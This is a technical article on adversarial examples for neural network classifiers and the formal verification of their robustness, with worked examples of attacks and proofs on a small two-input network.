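# Adversarial perturbations and the limits of formally verified neural networks

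## Decision boundaries, small input changes and what a verifier proves

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its answers fit a large collection of examples. A trained network can classify nearly every test image correctly and still change its answer when someone alters an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. An alteration chosen for that effect is called an adversarial perturbation. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that no such alteration exists within a stated set of inputs.

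Testing alone cannot guarantee how a network behaves on inputs that were not tested, and a test can cover only finitely many. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the space of possible inputs as effectively infinite. A proof covers every input in the set it is specified for.

Formal verification comes from ordinary software, where one can sometimes prove that a program computes exactly the function its author intended. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers this goal unrealistic for neural networks. Nobody can write down a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks to recognize one. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the predicted class.

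### Class scores, margin and decision boundary

In a typical network, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. Verification research deals mostly with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, which doesn't change their order.

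The margin at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its closest rival. The scores change with the input, and at some inputs the two highest are equal, so the margin is zero. These inputs make up the decision boundary, where the slightest change to the input can change the predicted class.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

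h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = h1 − h2 − 0.2

The number m is the score of class A minus the score of class B. The answer is A if m is positive and B otherwise, so the margin is m when the answer is A and −m when it is B. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same first layer in its worked examples.

Where both ReLUs pass their input through, m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.2 = 2·x2 − 0.2. Here x1 cancels, so the boundary is the horizontal line x2 = 0.1. Where x2 is larger than x1, the second ReLU returns zero, so m becomes x1 + x2 − 0.2 and the boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 0.2. The two pieces meet at (0.1, 0.1). Class A lies above them and class B below.

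### Measuring the size of a change

The size of an input change is usually measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single input number changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input number. If both inputs of the small network change by 0.05, the L-infinity norm is 0.05 and the L2 norm is about 0.07.

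The radius, written ε, is the largest change that a robustness claim allows, and the ball is the set of all inputs within that radius of a given input. The ball's shape depends on the norm used to measure the change. With two inputs, the L2 ball is a circle and the L-infinity ball is a square (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*). With many inputs, the two norms can give very different sizes for the same change. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so an L-infinity radius of 0.1 allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A radius is therefore meaningless unless its norm is given. Verification work favours L-infinity partly because its ball is a box, which is easy to describe with a few linear inequalities.

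The radius also has to be chosen with care. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that testing a negligible radius reveals little about the network's robustness, while a large radius includes inputs that truly belong to another class.

Here are five inputs to the small network, with their distances to the boundary in both norms.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | m | Class | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
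|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.25) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.3 | A | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| (0.3, 0.11) | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.02 | A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | A | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | B | 0.6 | 0.85 |

Two inputs can have the same margin but lie at different distances from the decision boundary. The inputs (0.3, 0) and (−1, 0) both have a margin of 0.2, but (−1, 0) is six times as far from the boundary in the L-infinity norm, because both ReLUs return zero around it and m stays flat over a wide area. A user can compute the margin by subtracting the scores, but a robustness claim is about the distance, which no one can read off the scores.

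Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the distance from an input to the decision boundary the maximal safe radius. It is 0.15 for (0.3, 0.25) and 0.01 for (0.3, 0.11). The second input is borderline at a radius of 0.05 because the boundary runs through the ball of that radius around it.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input altered in this way. They looked for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make a network assign a given image to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered image that the network got wrong and that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

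Their comparison of adversarial changes with random noise matters most for verification. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each made no errors on its training images when they added random noise of size 0.1. Adversarial changes with an average size of only 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the same images to zero. They describe the failing inputs as lying in low-probability pockets, which random sampling around an image rarely hits. A network can therefore pass any number of noise tests even when every test image has a failing input very close to it.

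The failures also carried over to other networks. Changes computed for a network with 200 units per layer caused errors on 20% of images in the 100-unit network, where larger random noise had caused none. Some adversarial examples also caused errors in networks trained on the other half of the data.

Far stronger versions of this kind of optimisation are now the normal way to attack a network. A successful attack finds an input on which the network fails. Even if an attack finds nothing, such an input may still exist, and only a proof can rule it out.

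### Local robustness

The property to prove is local robustness. Write S(x, k) for the score of class k at input x, and let c be the reference class. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and every class k other than c: S(x′, c) − S(x′, k) > 0

The double bars stand for the chosen norm. Equivalently, the smallest margin of c over any rival, anywhere in the ball, is positive. Li and colleagues use this form because it turns verification into a minimisation problem, in which one finds the smallest margin in the ball and checks its sign.

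Sources define the reference class c differently. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the class the network predicts at x, while Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the true label. Under the first definition, a network can be robust and still wrong at every point of the ball. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, therefore counts only test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a proof of robustness.

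The L-infinity ball of radius 0.05 around (0.3, 0.25) contains the points with x1 from 0.25 to 0.35 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.3. If x1 is at least x2, the small network has m = 2·x2 − 0.2, which is at least 0.2. If x1 is smaller than x2, then m = x1 + x2 − 0.2, which is at least 0.25. So m is positive throughout the ball, and the network is locally robust there. A complete proof like this one, for one input and one radius, is a certificate.

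The property is false at (0.3, 0.11) with the same radius of 0.05, because the ball contains the point (0.3, 0.06), where m = 0.36 − 0.24 − 0.2 = −0.08 and the answer is B. No verifier can therefore correctly certify this input at that radius.

A network with continuous scores that assigns some inputs to class A and others to class B must have a decision boundary, because any path from an A input to a B input has to leave class A somewhere. Inputs close enough to that boundary fail local robustness at any fixed radius. So a claim that such a network "is verified" cannot mean that it is locally robust everywhere. The claim has to be limited to particular inputs or exclude those near the boundary.

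### Three verdicts

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove or refute the property. It can return one of three verdicts:

- proved: the property holds for every input in the set;
- violated: the property fails, and the verifier supplies a counterexample, an input in the set at which it fails;
- undecided: the verifier could do neither within its method or its time limit.

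Verifiers use different names for their results. Liu and colleagues use "holds", "violated" and "unknown". Many tools treat the task as a search for a counterexample, so they print "unsat" (no counterexample can satisfy the conditions) for a proof and "sat" for a violation, which a newcomer can easily read the wrong way round. Some programs also return "violated" or "not verified" after an approximate calculation, without giving a counterexample. These results belong with the undecided ones because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the property may still be true.

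A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof because anyone can run the network on it, though rounding can make the result uncertain very close to the boundary. The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool that reports a violation against the verdict of other tools has to produce a valid counterexample. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided verdict earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

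Two properties of verifiers decide how much a verdict is worth.

A verifier is sound if it returns "proved" only when the property holds, and complete if, given enough time, it returns "proved" whenever the property holds.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that returns "undecided" for every question is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a program that is complete but unsound, which runs an attack and returns "proved" if the attack finds nothing. It never fails to approve a robust network, but it also approves every network whose weak points the attack missed. Safety requires soundness, because an unsound verifier can approve networks that aren't robust, while an incomplete one only fails to approve some that are.

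Definitions of completeness differ slightly. Liu and colleagues also require a complete verifier never to return "unknown", so it has to disprove false properties as well as prove true ones.

Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball instead of its exact value. If the bound is positive, so is the true minimum, and the network is proven robust in that ball. If it is negative, then as Li and colleagues note, either the network is not robust or the bound was too loose. Loose bounds matter most for inputs near the decision boundary. At (0.3, 0.11) with radius 0.009, the small network is robust, but its smallest margin in the ball is only 2 × 0.101 − 0.2 = 0.002, so a bound that is too low by 0.003 leaves the input undecided. The same error would not change the result at (0.3, 0.25).

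Complete verifiers avoid the ambiguity in principle, but they can take a long time. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. In practice, users set a time limit. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) observes that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the questions. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it resolves more of them when given more time.

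### The first verifiers

Early verification tools could handle only neural networks with at most about 20 hidden units. Two projects then extended verification to networks that people wanted to use.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska et al., 2016) presents DLV, a verifier for image classifiers. The user specifies a region around an image where every point should have the same class, and a family of manipulations such as scratches or changes in lighting. DLV divides the region into discrete steps and searches them exhaustively, working through the network layer by layer. The search is guaranteed to find any adversarial example that exists, provided the steps are so fine that comparing the class at the two ends of a step reveals any change in between.

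Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected to that condition in *Reluplex*. A proof by discretisation holds only if the finite set of points faithfully represents the infinite region, and there could be irregularities between the points. Huang and colleagues had a reasonable answer for images, since a digital pixel takes only 256 values and steps of one grey level miss no real image. But there are far too many images to check. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3 to the power 784 images, roughly 1 followed by 374 zeros. Huang and colleagues conceded that exploring a region in unit steps is impractical.

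Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, checks the continuous region directly. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can decide whether a counterexample exists. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states, so Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeatedly failing to satisfy that ReLU's constraint without splitting.

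Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs. They tested one network for local robustness at five arbitrary inputs and five L-infinity radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At one input, Reluplex found counterexamples at radius 0.05 and above and proved robustness at 0.025 and below, so the boundary lay between those two distances. Reluplex proved another input robust at all five radii, but the time needed rose from 6 seconds at radius 0.01 to 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. It timed out on some of the other properties they tried.

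The field has grown a great deal since, and thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Some cases still go undecided. One benchmark of 60 robustness questions about image classifiers deliberately included 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to resolve within 1,000 seconds.

Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but their implementation used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact arithmetic was too slow. They added checks on the accumulated rounding error and acknowledged that these did not guarantee soundness.

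### How a verified network can still fail

A network that a verifier has reported as robust can therefore still give a wrong answer. The input may lie outside every ball that the proofs covered. The verifier may have returned "undecided" for that input, which a summary percentage easily hides. The deployed network may round its sums differently from the network in the proof, and Szász and colleagues proved that soundness for exact arithmetic does not carry over to the running program. The verifier may have produced an incorrect result. The proof may also be correct but establish the wrong property, for example when the network gives the same wrong class throughout the ball.

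## Finding the small change that crosses the boundary

Attacking a network before trying to verify it can save time, because an attack is usually much faster than a proof, and a counterexample shows that the property being verified is false. The standard attacks rely on a simple piece of arithmetic that also partly explains why such small changes are enough to cross the boundary.

### Why tiny changes are enough

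Suppose that a class score is linear, w·x + b, a single weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. An attacker who may change each input number by at most ε does best to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of adversarial examples on this sum. If the average absolute weight across n pixels is m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The rise therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel, ε, stays the same.

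A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007. Changing one input number by ε moves the score by only 0.00007 on average, but changing all of them together can move it by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical effect of noise is 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03. This difference fits the noise tests by Szegedy and colleagues.

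An ε of 0.007 is realistic. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, and it corresponds to the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store. They also tested a truly linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, which still leaves the digits readable.

Neural networks are not linear, but the explanation depends on them being nearly linear over short distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and if the strict version of the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial counterpart should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the network bent more often in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result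 certainly rules out the strict version, but a function can bend many times and keep roughly the same overall slope, and attacks that rely on the slope do work.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a different cause in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers. They generated images that a standard network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated that these images spread over about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class. A set that nearly fills the space of images passes close to every image, so a small change to any image can move it into the set. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets. A calculation for idealised ellipsoids supports this correlation,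 but doesn't establish cause and effect.

Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) changed the amount of superposition in toy models and found that robustness changed with it. In a realistic image classifier, they showed only the reverse, that training for robustness changes superposition. They acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the mechanism.

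### Following the slope: FGSM and PGD

In a real network no single list of weights applies everywhere. Its place is taken by the gradient, which lists how steeply the output rises or falls with each input number at the current point. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here L is the loss, the quantity that training is meant to lower. It is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. ∇L(x) is its gradient at x, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The attack therefore moves each input number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

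At (0.3, 0.25), the small network from the previous section has m = 2·x2 − 0.2, and its answer is A. The slope of m is 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, so the attack leaves x1 unchanged and lowers x2. With ε = 0.16, one step reaches (0.3, 0.09), where h1 = 0.39 and h2 = 0.21. This gives m = −0.02, so the answer changes to B and the new point is a counterexample.

A single step can fail when the slopes change during the step. At (0.05, 0), m is −0.2 and the answer is B, so the attacker wants to raise m. The slopes are again 0 and 2, and FGSM with ε = 0.11 moves to (0.05, 0.11). Once x2 exceeds x1, however, the second ReLU switches off and both slopes become 1. At the end point m is −0.04 and the answer is still B, so FGSM has missed a counterexample inside the ball. One-step attacks tend to make networks look more robust than they are, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out.

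Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity ball, this means clipping each input number to within ε of its original value. From (0.05, 0) with α = 0.055, the first step reaches (0.05, 0.055). Both slopes there are 1, so the second step changes both inputs and reaches (0.105, 0.11), where m = 0.015 and the answer is A. A third step would reach (0.16, 0.165), which is outside the ball, so the projection would reduce x2 to 0.11.

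PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and the attacker repeats it from several such points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. They also conceded that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

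### DeepFool and bisection

FGSM and PGD need a radius in advance. A verifier's user often wants to know instead how far away the boundary is, and DeepFool estimates that distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the linear case, where the shortest L2 path to the boundary runs straight along the weight vector. If f(x) is the difference between two class scores and w is its gradient, the step is

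r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

For a real network, DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the class changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the estimated boundary with each other class and moves toward the nearest, which may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class. Since the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, the method multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it.

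At (0.3, 0.25), f is 0.3 and w is (0, 2), so the step is (0, −0.15), which lands on the boundary at (0.3, 0.1). Lengthening the step by 2% moves the point to (0.3, 0.097), where m = −0.006 and the answer is B.

On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison favors DeepFool because they gave FGSM a single ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, while DeepFool adapted to each image. At each step, DeepFool moves toward the boundary that looks nearest, and the researchers note that it may miss the smallest change.

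Bisection then removes the overshoot. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) uses DeepFool to cross the boundary, then repeatedly halves the line segment back towards the original image. In the small network, the segment runs from (0.3, 0.25), classified as A, to (0.3, 0.097), classified as B. The midpoint, (0.3, 0.1735), is classified as A, so it replaces the A end. After ten halvings, the two ends are 0.00015 apart and still have different classes. Such pairs are useful for testing verifiers because a tiny numerical error near the boundary can reverse the verdict. They locate the boundary along only one line, and the boundary may be closer to the original input in another direction.

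### What a failed attack leaves open

The small network also shows how an attack can fail completely on an input that isn't robust. At (−1, 0), every slope of m is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged at any radius, and PGD started from that point never moves. Yet the boundary is only 0.6 away in the L-infinity norm. The ball of radius 0.7 contains (−0.3, 0.7), where m = 0.2 and the answer is A.

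Random restarts help only if one of them lands in the corner of the ball where x1 + x2 is positive, which makes up about 4% of the ball. With twenty random starts, the chance that all of them miss it is more than 40%. For an image classifier, which has thousands of inputs rather than the two in this network, nobody can say in advance how small the corner is.

Researchers usually report the results of attacks as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is an upper bound on the true share, because a stronger attack can only lower it. Certified accuracy from a sound verifier is a lower bound. The gap between the two is the share of inputs that no attack has broken and the verifier has not proved safe.

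Failed attacks are reason for caution, not proof that a network is robust. Carlini, Katz and colleagues report in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017, updated 2018) that attackers had already broken seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, even though those defences had survived their inventors' own attacks. Designers can even build a network to hide its counterexamples from PGD. All of these attacks search only inside the ball, so they miss failures caused by larger changes such as rotations.

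Attacks have become much stronger since then. The usual benchmark is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. Salvatore and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight brightness levels. A standard network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images has a robust accuracy of 0%, while one of the most robust networks in their comparison reaches 71.07%.

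Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, looked for combinations of attacks that would beat AutoAttack. They chose the combinations on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, scoring each attack by how close it came to the best result of their whole pool of attacks. With the largest budget, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks in the L-infinity norm and on 12 in the L2 norm. The gains in the L-infinity norm were small, since AutoAttack already scored above 98% on all 13. It is reassuring that the strongest known attacks mostly give similar results, but they could all miss the same counterexamples, because the score compares attacks only with other attacks.

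### Proving which change is smallest

A complete verifier can measure how much larger an attack's change is than the smallest change that crosses the boundary. Carlini and colleagues did this with Reluplex, the early complete verifier. They first ran a strong attack to get an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, then used Reluplex to check for a counterexample within half that distance. Finding one lowered the upper limit, and proving that none existed raised the lower limit, which started at zero. They kept testing the midpoint between the limits until the limits were less than 0.001 apart.

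For the small network at (0.3, 0.25), the FGSM result gives an upper limit of 0.16. Queries at 0.08, 0.12 and 0.14 all return proofs, so the boundary lies between 0.14 and 0.16.

Carlini and colleagues found this computation practical only for a digit classifier with 72 hidden units. They took ten images and tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits, which made 90 searches per network and norm. On the standard network in the L-infinity norm, 38 of the 90 searches finished. For those 38, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a careful optimisation method, had found changes averaging 0.042, while the provably smallest changes averaged 0.038. The improvement, calculated for each case and then averaged, was about 12%.

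They read this as support for the view that gradient attacks are close to optimal. Although the attacks came close on average, in many cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. An attack that finds nothing closer than 0.06 would pass an input as robust at radius 0.05 even if the nearest counterexample were at 0.04. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled on a poorer solution. A small push towards the true nearest counterexample corrected it, but random pushes didn't help much, so restarts are less of a safeguard than they seem.

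The same method can test a defence. Carlini and colleagues compared the standard network with a copy also trained on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. On the 35 cases that finished for both networks, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can undo that gain on those cases, provided Reluplex made no rounding errors. The result is weaker evidence about the other 55, which include every case too hard for the verifier to finish.

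### How far each input is from the boundary

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of search on whole sets of images. For each correctly classified image, they looked for the critical ε, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct class. A network's robustness distribution is the collection of these values.

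They used 12 fully connected digit classifiers and up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. The candidate radii ran from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. To save time, they ran two verification queries at once, at different radii. A proof at the larger radius also holds at the smaller one, and a counterexample at the smaller radius is also valid at the larger one, so one query can often end the other early. On the training images, a search took an average of about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time. In a few cases, the verifier timed out or ran out of memory at radii between the largest one proved and the smallest one with a counterexample, so they recorded the largest proved radius as a conservative lower bound.

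For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were compatible with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, many inputs have fairly small radii and a few have very large ones. With about 100 images per network, a statistical test can easily miss departures from this distribution, so the result is weaker for the very smallest radii, which matter most for safety.

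One robust accuracy figure is not enough to compare two networks. At ε = 0.012, "net" was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and "relu_4_1024" on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. The order reverses, so the two must be about equally robust at some radius in between, and a test at only that radius would show no difference. But "net" has many more inputs that barely pass there, since it loses about 17 percentage points more of its images than "relu_4_1024" does between that radius and 0.04.

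Scionis and colleagues saw similar reversals when they attacked larger networks. On CIFAR-10, varying the L2 radius moved 17 of the 20 networks by at least five places in the ranking.

Borderline inputs also differ from one network to another. Bosman and colleagues compared how pairs of networks ranked the same test images by critical ε, and the average correlation was 0.39. A developer who retrains or replaces a network therefore can't reuse the old list of borderline inputs.

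Exact distances still cannot be computed for many larger networks. For one fully connected traffic-sign classifier, Bosman and colleagues could not resolve every radius between the largest proved robust and the smallest with a counterexample on 63% of the test images. After adversarial training with PGD, the share was 85%. They attribute these failures to queries being harder when the radius is close to the input's distance from the boundary.

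## Choosing which inputs the proof will cover

The distance searches in the previous section all started from a single image. A verifier can instead take any set of inputs that its user can describe with inequalities, and its proof covers only that set.

### Balls and boxes

For image classifiers, the proof usually covers an L-infinity ball around a test image. Ladner and colleagues report that one benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses balls of radius 1/255 around CIFAR-10 photographs, so each colour value can change by at most one brightness level.

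When each input number has a physical meaning, the user can define the set as a box by giving a range for each one. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, and a requirement might cover every situation in which another aircraft is close and approaching. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports results of this kind for a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which Cofer and two co-workers at Collins Aerospace analysed with the verifier Marabou. They found that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Checking a ball around a recorded encounter would have exposed that error only if the encounter was already very similar to the one that failed.

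There is no natural way to define a radius around a sentence, so researchers convert sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings. For the competition's safeNLP benchmark, Casadio and co-workers took sentences such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human. They produced variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it, then embedded the variants. The input set is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains these embeddings. A small classifier has to give every point in the box the same class, although most of those points are not the embedding of any sentence.

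A box can also contain far more inputs than its author meant to cover. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly along one axis or rotates about another. A single number describes the movement, so the possible images form a curve. The benchmark replaces this curve with a box in which each of 5,376 pixel values varies independently between the lowest and highest levels it reaches during the movement. A proof for the box covers every real camera position, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position could produce.

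### Writing a specification

Verifiers share a file format for these sets, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a violation, and the verifier searches for an input that fits the description. For the small network from the first section and the ball of radius 0.05 around (0.3, 0.25), the file could read:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.25))
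(assert (<= X_0 0.35))
(assert (>= X_1 0.20))
(assert (<= X_1 0.30))

(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

Here X_0 and X_1 are the inputs x1 and x2, and Y_0 is the output m. The four middle lines describe the ball. The last line describes the failure, in which m is zero or negative and the network answers B. No input satisfies all five conditions, so a correct verifier returns "unsat", which means the property is proved. If the ball is centered on (0.3, 0.11) instead, the bounds on X_1 become 0.06 and 0.16, and the verifier can return "sat" with the point (0.3, 0.06) as a counterexample.

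With ten classes, the last line becomes a list of nine conditions joined by "or", one for each rival class that might score at least as high as the reference class. If the author writes "and" by mistake, the verifier searches for an input on which all nine rivals score at least that high. It will probably find none and return "unsat", even for a network that is easy to fool. Swapping a lower and an upper bound is worse, because it makes the input set empty, and any property holds on an empty set. Preprocessing can cause a less obvious error. If the program divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, a radius of 8/255 has to become 32/255 in the file, or the proof covers a ball a quarter of the intended width. Checking that the original test image satisfies the input conditions, and that a known counterexample at a larger radius produces "sat", can help catch these errors.

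The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar. It can also describe several copies of one network, which is necessary for properties that compare two arbitrary inputs.

Some requirements did not fit the older format. The electrical constraints in a power grid benchmark needed sines and cosines, so its proposers built the constraint check into the network file. Anyone reviewing such a proof has to read the network file as well as the specification.

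### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

As the first section noted, a user cannot avoid choosing a set by proving local robustness everywhere, because inputs near the decision boundary fail. This applies to every classifier that gives at least two different answers, provided its input space is connected, meaning that a path inside the space joins any two inputs. The full proof is short:

1. Take any radius ε greater than zero, an input a with class A, and an input b with a different class.
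2. Join a to b by a path inside the input space. For images, a straight line will do.
3. Mark a row of points along the path from a to b, with each point less than ε from the next.
4. The first point has class A and the last does not, so somewhere in the row two neighbours have different classes. The path crosses a decision boundary between them.
5. Each of these neighbours lies in the other's ball, so the network is not locally robust at either.

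The argument does not depend on the network's weights or layers, so it holds however well the network is trained. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) state the same result the other way round: if a network must give one output throughout every ball, it must give the same output for all inputs.

Digital images form a grid rather than a continuous space, but this helps only at radii below 1/255, where the ball around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, so robustness is trivial. From 1/255 upwards, the proof covers changes in steps of one brightness level.

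If the input space is disconnected, a robustness property can cover every input without an exception near the decision boundary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, describe earlier methods that split the inputs by a categorical feature and compare only inputs in the same group. Within a group, however, no change in a continuous input may alter the class, which rules out most useful classifiers. For those classifiers, a property that covers all inputs needs an exception near the boundary, such as a minimum margin.

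The proof doesn't show how many inputs fail. If both inputs of the small network range from −1 to 1, 6.75% of that square lies within 0.05 of the decision boundary in the L-infinity norm. The result also applies only to classifiers. A network that estimates a quantity can satisfy a robustness property everywhere if the property allows small changes in the estimate.

### How much of the input space the balls cover

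Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image lies between 0 and 1, so the space of all possible images is a cube with 3,072 dimensions and volume 1. An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 is a smaller cube with sides of 16/255. Ten thousand such balls, one for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, have a total volume of at most

10,000 × (16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−3690

The figure is an upper limit because balls can overlap or extend beyond the edge of the cube. Even with a larger radius of 0.25, which allows enormous changes, ten thousand balls would fill only about 10^−921 of the cube.

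One objection is that volume is the wrong measure, because almost every point in the cube is coloured noise that no camera will ever record, and a network's behaviour on noise may not matter. The low dimension that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for real photographs supports this objection. So does engineering practice, since Cofer's list of assurance methods includes testing based on the lower-dimensional surface where real input data is concentrated.

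The reply is correct, but the balls still cover very few of the photographs a network will actually receive. A new photograph falls inside a test image's ball only if each of its 3,072 values is within eight brightness levels of the corresponding value in that image. Unless the photograph is nearly a duplicate, at least some of its values will differ by more than that.

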